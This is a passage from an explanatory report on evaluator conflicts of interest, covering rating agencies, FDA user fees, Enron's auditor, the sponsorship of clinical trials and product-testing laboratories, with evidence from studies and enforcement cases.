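The SEC's *In the Matter of S&P Global Ratings* (2022) found that S&P had broken the rule. S&P settled without admitting or denying the findings and paid $20 million. The rule applies even if the pressure does not change the rating, which makes it easier to enforce, since an investigator rarely knows what rating the analysts would have given without the pressure. But the rule binds only the agency, not the issuer, which also spoke to the analysts directly and threatened to sue on one call.

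Analysts can also worry about sales without prompting from the sales department. Sidley's *SEC Office of Credit Ratings Publishes Annual Staff Report on NRSROs* (2024) describes an analyst at a large agency who chaired rating committees and pressed colleagues to assign higher ratings for business reasons, once to please an issuer.

### Drug review fees in the United States

Drug companies have paid the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review their products since Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act in 1992. A company pays an application fee when it submits a drug, whether the FDA later approves or rejects it. In the year to September 2026, the fee was about $4.7 million for an application with clinical data.

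Companies also pay annual fees on approved drugs, but these fees do little to reward the FDA for approving another one. The law sets a total for the agency to collect and the agency adjusts its rates to reach it, so one more approval mostly spreads the same total over more products. A company also cannot take its application to a rival US regulator.

Drug companies have more influence as a group. Congress must renew the fees every five years, and each renewal comes with performance goals that the FDA has negotiated with them. In 2008 the FDA promised to decide on 90% of new drugs within ten months, or six months for priority drugs, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. The average review time had fallen from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001. The goals reward speed rather than approval, because a rejection also meets the deadline.

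Faster reviews may have led to more safety problems. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn examined new drugs approved between 1950 and 2005. After the fees began, approvals bunched up in the weeks before the deadlines. Compared with drugs approved at other times, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn by their makers for safety reasons. Their odds of later getting a "black box" warning, the most serious kind on a US drug label, were 4.4 times as high. Both estimates were very imprecise, because few drugs had such problems.

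The FDA disputed the link and identified errors in the data. Carpenter accepted some corrections but said the FDA's records also contained mistakes. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that, on the revised figures, 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline later had severe safety problems. That is about 13 drugs, so reclassifying a handful could change the result noticeably. Carpenter maintained that the original conclusions were right.

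In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) used a larger set of safety measures and again linked approvals just before the deadline to later problems. Deadlines may not fully explain this link, because a drug with doubtful safety data can take longer to review and so may reach the deadline.

The fees are up for renewal because the current law expires in September 2027. Industry representatives and the FDA held 127 negotiating sessions, according to *BIO 2026* (Orelli, 2026). FDA minutes show that ten agency officials and seven industry representatives, including staff from Pfizer, Amgen and Bayer, went over the draft text together in March (FDA, 2026). Patient and consumer groups met separately with the agency. At one of these meetings in May, officials told them that the negotiations with industry were over (FDA, 2026).

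The companies appear to have won at least one large concession. The FDA had wanted to charge companies an extra $10 million if they first tested a drug on people outside the United States. BioCentury's *Industry shifts FDA from punitive to reward-based America First PDUFA policy* (2026) reports that the two sides moved to a $2 million discount for companies that run those first trials in the United States.

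The FDA published the proposed goals for 2028 to 2032 in August 2026. The goals would let the agency extend a review deadline once at its own discretion, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026). That might relieve some of the pressure that worried Carpenter. Public comments closed on October 16, and the FDA must send its recommendations to Congress by January 15, 2027, according to Akin's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* (2026). If Congress does not act, the FDA will lose the power to collect the fees. A breakdown in talks with all the applicants would hurt the agency far more than disappointing any one of them.

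### Enron's consulting payments to its auditor

In 2000 Enron paid Arthur Andersen about $25 million for auditing its accounts and $27 million for other work, including consulting and tax advice. The audit fee did not depend on Andersen's opinion of the accounts, but Enron's managers could still reward or punish the firm by expanding or cutting the consulting. They could do this at any time and without publicity, whereas firing the auditor would have alarmed investors.

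Andersen expected its relationship with Enron to grow. In February 2001 the firm's partners met to discuss whether to keep Enron as a client despite concerns about its accounting, and they decided to do so. An email summarising the meeting noted that Enron's fees could reach $100 million a year.

Enron does not prove that consulting income corrupts audits in general. The audit fee alone gave Andersen a strong reason to keep the client, and studies published soon after the collapse had conflicting results. Richard Frankel, Marilyn Johnson and Karen Nelson found in 2002 that companies whose auditors earned a larger share of their fees from other services made larger accounting adjustments and were more likely to narrowly meet earnings forecasts. That year, Mark DeFond, K. Raghunandan and K.R. Subramanyam found no evidence that such fees made auditors less willing to warn that a company might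 fail.

Congress did not wait for researchers to agree. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars an accounting firm from selling these services to a listed company that it audits:

- bookkeeping
- design of financial information systems
- valuations and fairness opinions
- actuarial services
- internal auditing
- management and human resources functions
- brokerage, investment advice and investment banking
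- legal and other expert services unrelated to the audit

Other services, including most tax advice, remain legal if the company's audit committee approves them in advance. The committee consists of independent directors, and the act gave it the power to hire, pay and oversee the auditor. An SEC rule prevents audit partners from earning commissions for selling other services to the companies they audit. Accounting firms can still run large consulting businesses, but they often have to choose between a company's audit and its consulting work.

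Money and Banking judged that the restrictions on auditors seemed to be working, but noted that rating agencies still earn substantial income from other services. Baghai and Becker's study of Indian rating agencies found that agencies gave higher ratings to issuers that bought other services from them than rival agencies gave the same issuers. These issuers also defaulted more often than their ratings implied, and both effects grew with the amount they paid. Fixing the price of ratings would not have prevented this, because the extra payments were for other services.

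### Paying for accuracy

Pay that depends on the result is harmful when it rewards a favourable answer, but a fee can also reward an accurate one. The client could pay part of the fee into an account and release it years later if the evaluator's report proves correct. This requires someone to be able to check whether the report was correct, which is much harder for a ten-year bond than for the pollution readings in Gujarat.

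Even when the outcome becomes known, a single bond reveals little about the quality of its rating. A bond with a 10% risk of default will usually survive, so an agency that reported a 2% risk will usually look right. Statisticians have designed formulas that still make honesty the best policy on average. One of them is

*pay* = *F* − *k* × (*r* − *x*)²,

where *F* is the basic fee, *k* sets the size of the penalty, *r* is the probability of default that the agency reports, and *x* is 1 if the bond defaults and 0 if it does not. An agency that believes the risk is 10% minimises its expected penalty by reporting 10%.

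The incentive is weak, however. If *k* is $100,000, reporting 2% instead of 10% costs the agency only $640 on average. In the rehiring model, honesty costs the agency $450,000 in future business, so *k* would have to be about $70 million to outweigh that loss. An honest agency that had reported 10% would then owe about $57 million if the bond defaulted.

Judging an agency on many bonds reduces the role of luck, but less so for the safest grades, where defaults are rare. Suppose an agency gives its top rating to 200 bonds that each have a 0.5% risk of default, when the grade should mean a 0.1% risk. If the defaults are independent, there is still a 37% chance that none will occur. In a severe recession, many bonds could default together, and a careful agency could lose its deferred fees along with a careless one.

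Rhee's *Incentivizing Credit Rating Agencies under the Issuer Pay Model* proposes that agencies compete for part of their pay while issuers continue to pay for ratings. Comparing agencies with one another partly adjusts for a recession that hurts them all. But an agency afraid of coming last may copy its rivals' methods, and investors would then lose the benefit of independent opinions.

Outcomes also tend to expose only one kind of mistake. If the FDA approves a dangerous drug, patients may eventually discover the harm, but if it rejects a good one, nobody may learn of the error because the drug never reaches patients. An evaluator whose deferred fee depends on avoiding visible failures therefore has a reason to be too strict. A useful warning may also prevent the failure it predicts. If a laboratory reports that a car seat's buckle is likely to break and the manufacturer replaces it, no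 later accident will show that the laboratory was right.

### When the client can still change evaluator

The issuer in the S&P case threatened to take its business elsewhere rather than offering more money for a AAA rating, so a ban on contingent fees would not have stopped it. Auditors face the same threat, although Sarbanes-Oxley moved the decision to hire them from a company's managers to its audit committee.

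Publicity can make a company's threat to fire its auditor less credible. A listed US company that changes its auditor must announce the change within four business days and disclose any recent disagreements over its accounts. The former auditor must state in a letter whether it agrees with the company's version of events. A company that fires a strict auditor therefore risks drawing attention to the accounts it wanted approved.

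A longer contract also helps, as long as the client cannot cancel it. Suppose an evaluator in the rehiring model has a five-year contract and finds a serious fault in the first year. Its income for the next four years is safe, so an honest report puts only later business at risk. The expected cost of honesty falls from $450,000 to about $295,000. The cost then rises each year as renewal approaches, returning to $450,000 in the fifth.

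## Who controls design, data and publication in clinical trials

The sponsor of a drug trial usually writes the trial plan and often owns the data, so it rarely needs to threaten an evaluator with dismissal. Companies fund an estimated 70% of trials, and a late-stage trial costs about $35 million on average, according to figures cited in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024). Public sources such as Italy's levy on drug promotion are too small to replace that money. Most safeguards therefore leave the sponsor paying but limit its control over the design, data and publication.

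### How a sponsor can shape a trial

Suppose a company wants to test a new antidepressant. Its staff write a protocol that sets out who can take part, which treatments they will receive and how doctors will measure the results. The company can make its drug look better by comparing it with a weak rival. Oostrom found that, in trials of psychiatric drugs, sponsors tested their products against less effective competitors than other funders did.

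The dose of the rival drug and the choice of patients also matter. Too low a dose makes the rival less effective, and too high a dose causes side effects. In 2001, a trial backed by Pfizer, which sold the antidepressant Zoloft, found that the herbal remedy St John's wort did not work for major depression. Critics objected that the patients were seriously depressed, a group even the remedy's advocates did not expect it to help.

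The protocol should also name the main outcome. A depression trial can count the patients whose symptom scores fall by half or compare average scores, after either six or eight weeks. If researchers measure ten independent outcomes for a useless drug, using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, there is a 22% chance that at least one will significantly favour the drug. A company that can choose the main outcome afterwards could then pick that one and report the trial as a success.

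During the trial, the company might check the results as they come in and stop when they look favourable. With five evenly spaced checks, the chance that a useless drug will show a statistically significant difference from its comparator at least once rises from 5% to about 14%. Half of these false positives would favour the drug.

After the trial, statisticians must decide how to count patients who left early. Their choice can matter a lot in psychiatry, where an average of 29% of patients in Oostrom's sample dropped out.

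Finally, the company decides whether to publish. If it runs four honest trials and publishes only the best, the published result will be too favourable by about one standard error on average, which is the typical size of the chance error in a single trial. The arithmetic is the same as for ratings shopping, except that the company chooses among results instead of evaluators. Assigning investigators by lottery would not prevent this bias.

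### Sponsored trials report better results

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a Cochrane systematic review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues (2017), pooled research on the sponsorship of drug and device studies. It included 75 papers, which, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, compared more than 8,000 trials. Company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as others to report that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If half of the other studies reported that the product worked, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64% of sponsored studies did.

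The reviewers rated the evidence on efficacy moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions low. They had too little data to say whether sponsorship affected reports of harm.

Sponsored studies assigned patients to treatments at random about as well as other studies did, and they more often reported satisfactory blinding, which keeps patients and doctors from knowing who receives which treatment. But their conclusions agreed with their results less often, so a reader who checks only the randomisation and blinding could miss the bias.

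Oostrom looked for the effect of sponsorship in 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics. Many of these drugs had been compared with the same rival in several trials funded by different companies. Wyeth, for example, sold the antidepressant Effexor and funded 14 trials comparing it with Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of them, but in only one of three trials with other funding.

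The method compares a drug's lead over its rival when the drug's maker is involved with its lead when the maker is not. In trials of paroxetine that its maker sponsored, 47% of patients on the drug improved, compared with 31% on a placebo. In the other trials, the figures were 25% and 23%. The sponsorship effect for paroxetine is therefore

(47 − 31) − (25 − 23) = 14 percentage points.

Across all the drugs, sponsorship increased a drug's measured advantage by 0.17 standard deviations, about half the average of 0.35. A sponsored drug was also 10 percentage points more likely to show a statistically significant benefit, compared with a base rate of 24%. The effect was larger when all the trials of a pair of drugs had industry funding, as would be expected when two competing manufacturers want opposite results.

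### Do companies simply test better drugs?

A company that spends $35 million on a trial has good reason to choose a promising drug, so its trials could have better results than a university's even without bias. Oostrom found that companies do fund trials of more effective drugs, so a simple comparison between company trials and other trials exaggerates the effect of sponsorship. Comparing trials of the same two drugs removes this problem, along with the effect of choosing a weak comparison drug.

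Timing could explain part of the effect, because companies tend to test their drugs earlier than others do, and a drug may win approval partly because of lucky early results that later trials fail to match. When Oostrom adjusted for the time since approval, about four-fifths of the effect remained. Adjusting for the dose, the length of the trial and the patients' age, sex and severity of illness made little difference.

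This answers the objection well for older antidepressants, which several funders have tested. It provides much less evidence about new drugs, because Oostrom found no pair of drugs tested with different sponsors among those that did not yet face generic competition. For antipsychotics alone, the effect was not statistically significant. Sponsors may also have designed their trials in favourable ways that do not appear in the data.

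Most of the sponsorship effect seems to come from unpublished trials. When a sponsored drug's advantage was one standard deviation larger, the trial was 15 percentage points more likely to be published. For drugs without a sponsor, the difference was 3 points and not statistically significant. Adding 77 known but unpublished trials to the sample reduced the effect by 20%. Oostrom estimates that hidden trials could explain between half and 90% of the effect, but this estimate depends on assumptions about trials that nobody outside the companies has seen.

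Regulators see some trials that journals do not publish. In 2008, Erick Turner and colleagues compared 74 antidepressant trials in the FDA's files with the medical literature. The FDA had judged 38 of them positive, and 37 of those appeared in journals. Of the other 36, 22 were not published, 11 were published as apparent successes, and three were published as failures. The FDA could consider all 74 trials when deciding whether to approve the drugs, but doctors who relied on journals saw only the published accounts.

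### Public registration

Registration makes it harder to hide a trial or change its main outcome. Before enrolling patients, the sponsor lists the trial and its planned outcomes in a public database such as ClinicalTrials.gov, which the US government runs. Member journals of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors will not publish a trial that began on or after July 1, 2005 unless it was registered this way.

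Oostrom found that the sponsorship effect was 0.22 standard deviations in trials published before this change and about 0.07 afterwards. The effect was also smaller in registered trials than in unregistered ones, though that evidence is weaker because only 12% of the sample was registered. Registration may not explain all of the decline, because attitudes to openness were changing at the same time and Congress passed a law on reporting results in 2007.

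*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) found an even larger change in 55 large heart trials of drugs and dietary supplements, all funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a US government agency. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

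Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other measure of heart health. Their investigators might have presented these trials as successes if they had not declared a main outcome. Kaplan and Irvin also ruled out tougher comparators as an explanation, since about 60% of trials in each period used a placebo.

These numbers are weaker evidence for registration than they appear. Eighteen of the 25 later trials received their first funding before 2000, the year ClinicalTrials.gov opened, so their investigators could not have registered them there before the work began. The outcomes that trials measured also changed. About ten of the 17 early successes were on measures such as blood pressure, weight or the condition of the arteries, which are easier to improve than rates of death, stroke or heart attack. Only four of the later trials used such a measure as their main outcome.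 Heart drugs had also improved by 2000, which left less room for new ones to help.

Null results are common in very large trials generally. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* found that 33 of 120 such trials (about 28%) significantly favoured the treatment on the main outcome. This is well above 8%, but about half of Kaplan and Irvin's figure for the years before 2000.

The heart study also provides little evidence about drug companies in particular, because a government agency was the main funder in both periods. It concerns a temptation that any researcher can face after years of work on a trial.

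Registration can show that a trial is missing but cannot supply its results. Oostrom identified 163 antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010 that should have qualified for the sample, but by about 2015 the sample included results for only 23% of them.

### Data monitoring committees

Someone has to monitor the results of a running trial, because patients may be coming to harm. If the sponsor does this, it can stop the trial when that suits its interests. Many large trials therefore have a data monitoring committee, a small group of outside doctors and statisticians who see the results for each treatment while the sponsor and investigators do not. The committee can recommend that the trial continue, change or stop.

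Statisticians set the stopping rules in advance and make them strictest early in the trial. In a trial with five planned looks at the data, one common rule lets the committee declare success at the second look only if chance alone would produce a difference that large about once in 800 trials. By the last look, the threshold is close to the usual one in 20. This keeps the overall risk of a false alarm at 5%.

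The monitoring board worked as intended in one of the heart trials in Kaplan and Irvin's sample, the Women's Health Initiative trial of combined hormone therapy. In 2002, the board recommended stopping the trial because the risks had come to outweigh the benefits. Wyeth, which sold the tablets, supplied them free of charge, but the government ran the trial.

A committee has less power when a company is in charge of the trial, because the company usually appoints and pays the members, and they can only give advice. *Are investigators' access to trial data and rights to publish restricted* (Paludan-Müller, Ogden and colleagues, 2021) used freedom of information requests to obtain the documents for 42 trials with industry involvement that Danish ethics committees had approved in 2012 and 2013. The sponsor could look at the data during the trial in eight of them and could not in 14. The documents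 for the other 20 were unclear on this point.

In 23 trials, the sponsor could stop early for any reason. A monitoring committee cannot prevent this because it has no money to continue the trial itself. A sponsor that can also see the data can end a study that is going badly and blame a change in business plans.

Even a well-run committee can produce a misleading result by stopping a trial early. A trial is most likely to cross the threshold for success when chance favours the drug. Paludan-Müller and colleagues cite a 2010 review that found that trials stopped early for benefit exaggerated the effect by 29% compared with trials of the same treatment that ran to the end. Setting the stopping rules in advance did not remove the bias. Regulators approved Eli Lilly's drotrecogin alfa, for example, based on a trial that ended early because the drug appeared to work. A later trial found no significant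 benefit, and the company withdrew the drug in 2011.

### JAMA's rule on independent analysis

Companies often analyse their own trials. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 industry-sponsored trials, and in 123 of them only company analysts handled the statistics. Results favoured the sponsor in 93% of those 123 trials and 87% of the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. Successful trials are more likely to become highly cited, and almost every trial in this sample favoured its sponsor, so the sample could hardly reveal a large effect.

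In July 2005, the medical journal JAMA began requiring a statistician at an academic institution to analyse any industry-sponsored trial it published. Other major journals did not adopt the rule. Wager, Mhaskar and colleagues (2010), in *JAMA Published Fewer Industry-Funded Studies*, counted the trials with any commercial funding or support in JAMA and two rival journals during the three years before the change and the three years after it.

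| Journal | Commercially supported trials, July 2002 to June 2005 | Commercially supported trials, July 2005 to June 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| JAMA | 107 of 178 (60%) | 63 of 133 (47%) |
| New England Journal of Medicine | 155 of 258 (60%) | 196 of 276 (71%) |
| The Lancet | 106 of 199 (53%) | 129 of 210 (61%) |

It is uncertain whether companies sent JAMA fewer trials after the rule took effect or editors rejected more, because the journal could not provide acceptance rates by funder. Before the rule took effect, there were rumours that companies would boycott JAMA. The table is consistent with a boycott, and total submissions fell by about 7% between 2005 and 2006, but they partly recovered the following year.

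The mix of trials lost counts against a simple boycott. Only 10 of the 44 were funded entirely by industry, a fall from 49 to 39. The other 34 had joint funding or had received only drugs or equipment from a company. Academic statisticians usually analyse such trials anyway, so the rule should hardly have affected them.

JAMA dropped the requirement in 2013 after finding that the extra analyses did not significantly change results, according to *Factors influencing the statistical planning, design, conduct, analysis and reporting of trials*. Company statisticians may have been doing honest work anyway, or the requirement may have worked as a deterrent, since a company that expects a second analysis has reason to get the first one right. JAMA still asks for at least one author who is independent of the commercial funder, has access to the data and takes responsibility for the analysis.

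A second statistician can find errors in the data but cannot fix a badly chosen comparator or recover a trial that the company never submitted. Companies can also avoid a single journal's rule by publishing elsewhere. The editors' registration requirement was harder to avoid because many leading journals imposed it together.

### Publication clauses in trial contracts

The doctors who run a trial may have no right to publish a disappointing result. In *Begraensninger i publikationsrettighederne i industriinitierede kliniske forsøg*, the Danish version of a 2006 study, Gøtzsche, Hróbjartsson and colleagues examined the protocols of 44 industry trials from 1994 and 1995. In 22 of them, the sponsor owned the data or had to approve the manuscript. Another 18 contained other restrictions, and only four had none. The published articles did not mention any of these restrictions. Protocols from 2004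 contained similar ones.

The investigators named on an article may not have written it. *Ghost authorship in industry-initiated randomised trials*, by the same group, re-examined the 44 trials and found no protocol or publication that explicitly stated that the investigators would write or had written the manuscript.

Little had changed by 2012. Paludan-Müller and colleagues found restrictions on publication in 29 of the 32 trials that industry fully sponsored, but in only one of the ten that a company supported and someone else led. The sponsor could delay publication in 21 of the 42 trials, and in 13 the investigators had to accept the sponsor's comments on the manuscript. None of the consent forms for the restricted trials mentioned the restrictions to patients, although many people volunteer for trials to advance medical knowledge.

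Some of these clauses have a reasonable purpose. Most of the Danish trials involved several hospitals, and a doctor who published one hospital's results early could misrepresent the whole trial. A sponsor may also need time to file a patent, much as AI developers cite trade secrets when they seek control over evaluators' reports. A short delay for these reasons does less damage than a right to rewrite the conclusions. Paludan-Müller and colleagues nevertheless want to ban all restrictions on publishing research that involves volunteers.

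Universities could refuse the worst clauses. In a 2004 survey of 107 US medical schools, about 85% said they would not let a sponsor revise manuscripts or decide whether to publish. *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights* (Kasenda et al., 2016) cites this survey and reports that 86% of the industry protocols that mentioned publication gave the sponsor a right to review or reject the manuscript. Both figures can be true because many schools that forbid a veto still let the sponsor review the manuscript. But a company can take its trial to a hospital with weaker rules, so one strict university has little bargaining power.

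### Laws on reporting results

Results reporting laws require disclosure regardless of journal decisions or contract terms. In the United States, sponsors of most trials of FDA-regulated products after the earliest phase must post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of completion, whether or not the trial succeeded.

Many sponsors still do not comply. An FDA analysis (2026) found no results for 29.6% of the trials that were past their deadline and very likely covered by the law. On March 30, 2026, the agency sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials. Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, blamed companies for suppressing unfavourable results, but some of the trials had public funding.

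The FDA can follow a reminder with a formal notice and then a fine of up to $10,000 a day (Citeline, May 2026). At that rate, a year's delay would cost $3.65 million, about a tenth of the average cost of a late-stage trial. As of 2020, the agency had never imposed such a fine, according to an investigation that Oostrom cites. It has recently gone beyond reminders in at least a few cases. The latest noncompliance letters went to Duchesnay and Addex in October (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

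Companies do better at completing and reporting trials when the regulator has asked for them. RAPS's *Study* describes research published in July 2026 on trials that the FDA required, or companies promised, when it approved a drug. Companies completed these trials for nearly nine in ten drugs, and most of the results became public. The trials may be harder to neglect because the FDA already expects each one.

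European Union law gives sponsors 12 months to post results from trials in adults and six months for trials in children, unless they get an extension. In a June letter with other health groups, Health Action International (2026) reminded regulators that sponsors must provide both a scientific summary and one for the general public. The letter followed a study of the first 234 drug trials whose results were due. Sponsors had reported 116 on time and 20 late, and had published no substantive results for the other 98 (Bruckner, *Half of clinical trials of medicines in Europe violate new transparency law*).

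The European Medicines Agency now publishes its own figures, which look far better than outside researchers' counts. Bruckner (2026) writes in *European Medicines Agency takes multiple steps to improve clinical trial reporting* that, by the agency's count, fewer than 10% of trials due to report are missing results. Some sponsors may have submitted overdue results after the agency promised action in July. Outside researchers also cannot see every extension regulators have granted, so they may count some trials as late that are not.

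The two counts also differ in what qualifies as a result. In the earlier study, researchers looked inside the documents. Some had no data on the main outcome or had the data blacked out, and others lacked the summary for the public, according to an August 2026 Citeline article. Regulators do not appear to check for such gaps, Bruckner says. The 10% figure is therefore best read as the share of trials with nothing posted, and the share without usable results is probably higher.

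Non-commercial sponsors can be worse than companies at reporting trial results. An earlier Oxford study of 7,274 trials on an older European register found that sponsors had reported only 49.5% of them, but Endpoints News's *Pharma companies outperform institutions in European clinical trial reporting* notes that companies did better than universities, hospitals and charities. A university may leave a trial unreported because the researcher has moved on or nobody has paid for the paperwork, and removing the commercial sponsor would not solve either problem.

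### Access to patient-level data

A posted summary contains only the numbers the sponsor calculated. To check them, an outside researcher needs the protocol and the anonymised record of each patient. With these, the researcher can see whether the sponsor changed the main outcome, left out patients or described side effects in milder terms. The Health Effects Institute organised the same kind of check for the Harvard study of air pollution.

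Sponsors share protocols much more readily than data. Of the 409 industry-sponsored trials in the study of highly cited research, 359 had a full protocol available and 336 had a statistical plan. Data from only five had been shared, though data from some of the others may have been available on request. Gøtzsche told The Hospitalist that sponsors had blacked out so much of the protocols his group received that they were "rather useless" for comparison with later publications. The redactions covered the analysis plan, the sponsor's access to interim data and publication rights.

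When a sponsor shares data, it can require researchers to submit a plan, sign a contract and work on a secure computer system. These conditions protect patients' privacy but add to the cost of checking the results, which usually nobody pays for. The SEC's data-sharing rule for rating agencies has the same weakness.

In Study 329, the drug company now called GlaxoSmithKline tested paroxetine on 275 adolescents with depression. A 2001 journal article described the drug as effective and generally well tolerated. Joanna Le Noury and colleagues later obtained the patient records and reanalysed the trial following its original protocol. In a 2015 article, they found that paroxetine was no better than a placebo on any of the outcomes specified in advance, and that it increased serious harms, including suicidal behaviour.

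## Internal separation and outside checks at product testing laboratories

Checking a drug trial usually requires the sponsor's records, but anyone can buy a toy in a shop and test it again. Regulators can therefore check a product laboratory's work without the manufacturer's help, and they generally let manufacturers choose and pay the laboratory.

In the United States, the maker or importer of a children's product must send samples to a laboratory accepted by the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC). The company then issues its own safety certificate based on the results. CPSC's *Requirements Pertaining to Third Party Conformity Assessment Bodies* (2013) states that the product must meet the safety rules even if it has a certificate, so a manufacturer that finds a lenient laboratory still risks a recall.

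### Laboratories that belong to the manufacturer

Congress created this system in 2008, after a wave of recalls of toys with lead paint. The law normally requires testing by a laboratory that the manufacturer does not own, manage or control. But a manufacturer can use its own laboratory if the CPSC accepts it as "firewalled".

According to CPSC's *Lab Accreditation*, the commission must first find that the laboratory would protect consumers at least as well as an independent one. The laboratory must also have procedures that:

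- protect its results from undue influence by the manufacturer or anyone else with an interest in them;
- ensure that the CPSC hears immediately of any attempt to hide or influence results;
- allow people to report such attempts to the CPSC in confidence.

Suppose a chemist at a toy company's laboratory finds too much lead in a batch of paint, and a production manager asks for a new sample and tells the chemist to discard the first result. The chemist's training should make clear that this is undue influence. The laboratory must tell the CPSC at once, and the chemist can report it confidentially if the laboratory's director is reluctant to.

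In 2010 the CPSC accepted four more firewalled laboratories, bringing the total to 11. Two of the four belonged to Mattel, which had recalled large numbers of toys over lead paint in 2007.

Manufacturers that use an outside laboratory have similar duties. Under CPSC's *Undue influence* rule, company officials must declare in writing that pressure on a laboratory is unacceptable. The relevant staff must attend training and sign a statement that they attended. These duties fall on the client, unlike those under the rule that separates sales from ratings.

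The weakness of both rules is that they depend on employees reporting their own company. In June 2021, as the commissioners considered a firewalled laboratory at the Chinese company Guangsheng M&P Manufacturing, Commissioner Peter Feldman questioned whether the CPSC could supervise such laboratories. Product Safety Letter's *CPSC Supervision of Firewalled Labs Gets Airing* (2021) reports that the agency could only review documents, such as policies on undue influence and whistleblowers. Staff told Feldman that accreditation bodies, which inspect laboratories against a technical standard, did more thorough reviews. The commissioners accepted the laboratory 4–0 but split 2–2 on whether staff could handle its later reviews, so the commissioners kept that job.

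In June 2025 the CPSC removed a firewalled laboratory belonging to Jetta, a Chinese toy manufacturer, from its active list pending more information.

An in-house laboratory is not obviously more biased than an outside one. The manufacturer controls its staff's pay and promotion, but the laboratory does not have to compete for the manufacturer's business. An outside laboratory employs its own staff but can lose the manufacturer's account. The 2008 law requires special permission for in-house testing, but not for testing by an outside laboratory that depends on the manufacturer's business.

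### The laboratory standard and accreditation

The CPSC accepts only laboratories accredited under ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories. The 2017 version forbids a laboratory to let commercial, financial or other pressures compromise its impartiality. The laboratory must keep looking for risks to its impartiality, including those from its ownership, contracts and sales commissions, and show how it eliminates or reduces each one. But the standard allows clients to choose and pay their laboratory. A laboratory that earns 40% of its revenue from one manufacturer could comply by recording the risk and keeping its sales staff away from its testers.

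Assessors from an accreditation body visit the laboratory, examine its records and watch its staff at work. They also check its performance in proficiency tests, in which several laboratories measure the same material and an organiser compares the results. These tests are good at revealing incompetence but much less useful for detecting favouritism, because the laboratory usually knows it is being tested and has no client to please.

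Laboratories generally pay for their own accreditation, so accreditation bodies can in turn depend on revenue from the laboratories they assess. European Union law deals with this by having each country appoint a single national accreditation body and barring these bodies from competing with one another. The United States has several, and a laboratory that finds one too strict can apply to another.

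US workplace rules are stricter about ownership. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) bars employers from using certain equipment, including much electrical equipment, unless a laboratory it recognises has certified it. The laboratory must be completely independent of the equipment's manufacturers and vendors and of employers who must use certified equipment, with no exception for firewalled laboratories. After certifying a product, it must also inspect factories to check that later units match the one it tested.

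OSHA's rules once named only two organisations, Underwriters Laboratories and Factory Mutual. After a competitor, MET Laboratories, sued, OSHA opened the system to others in 1988. Manufacturers could then choose among laboratories, which can lower prices and shorten delays but also makes it easier to look for a lenient one.

### Why regulators have removed laboratories

BACL Dongguan, a Chinese laboratory, used another laboratory's address and emblem on about 690 test reports over roughly ten years despite being accredited. The CPSC permanently withdrew its acceptance of the laboratory in April 2024.

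In January 2026 the CPSC (2026) removed four more Chinese laboratories. Investigators found that one had falsified reports and moved premises without telling the agency. Two others had hidden the suspension or loss of their accreditation. The fourth had certified furniture that later failed independent tip-over tests.

In the two cases of hidden accreditation problems, the accreditation body had acted, but the laboratory had not told the CPSC. The same problem arose in February 2025, when an email from Amazon prompted the CPSC to ask China's accreditation body about the laboratory Dongguan BST, and the body confirmed that the laboratory was no longer accredited. A regulator that relies on accreditation needs to hear directly from the accreditation body when a laboratory's status changes.

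The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio equipment, found another kind of fraud by examining paperwork. The FCC's *In Latest 'Bad Labs' Move, Chairman Carr Announces Enforcement Action* (2026) describes a laboratory in Dongguan, SLG-CPC, that admitted copying data between test reports for 33 device registrations, often for completely different products. The laboratory blamed inadequate checks by its review staff. The companies that certify devices must send the test data to the FCC, so the agency can look for duplicates without repeating the tests.

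Most of the FCC's recent removals concern who owns a laboratory. Under a rule adopted in May 2025, the FCC had rejected or removed 23 laboratories by June 2026 because of ties to countries it classes as foreign adversaries. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Withdraws Four Product Test Lab Approvals Citing Control by 'Foreign Adversary'* lists four of them, including a Chinese joint venture of the German testing company TÜV Rheinland. These removals address national security, and a device maker still chooses and pays its laboratory.

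The FCC's April 2026 order, *Promoting the Integrity and Security of Telecommunications Certification Bodies*, addresses the commercial problem more directly. The FCC directs its staff to set up a confidential reporting channel because business relationships may discourage people in the industry from reporting misconduct. It also warns that false test results may breach the impartiality rules in ISO/IEC 17025. But it declined, for now, to stop certifiers from reviewing tests by a laboratory with the same owner.

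The CPSC may find it harder to follow up on its own cases. Retail Consumer Products Law, a legal blog, reports that the agency planned to cut its workforce by a third. Since August 2025 the agency has had only one commissioner, Feldman. Former staff interviewed for Consumer Reports' *The Tiny Government Agency That Protects Americans From Dangerous Products Is Broken* fear that it is weaker than ever. But in July 2026 the agency announced that importers must now file their safety certificates electronically (CPSC, 2026), which gives it more data and should make it easier to trace shipments that relied on a discredited laboratory.

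### Vehicle emissions tests in New York

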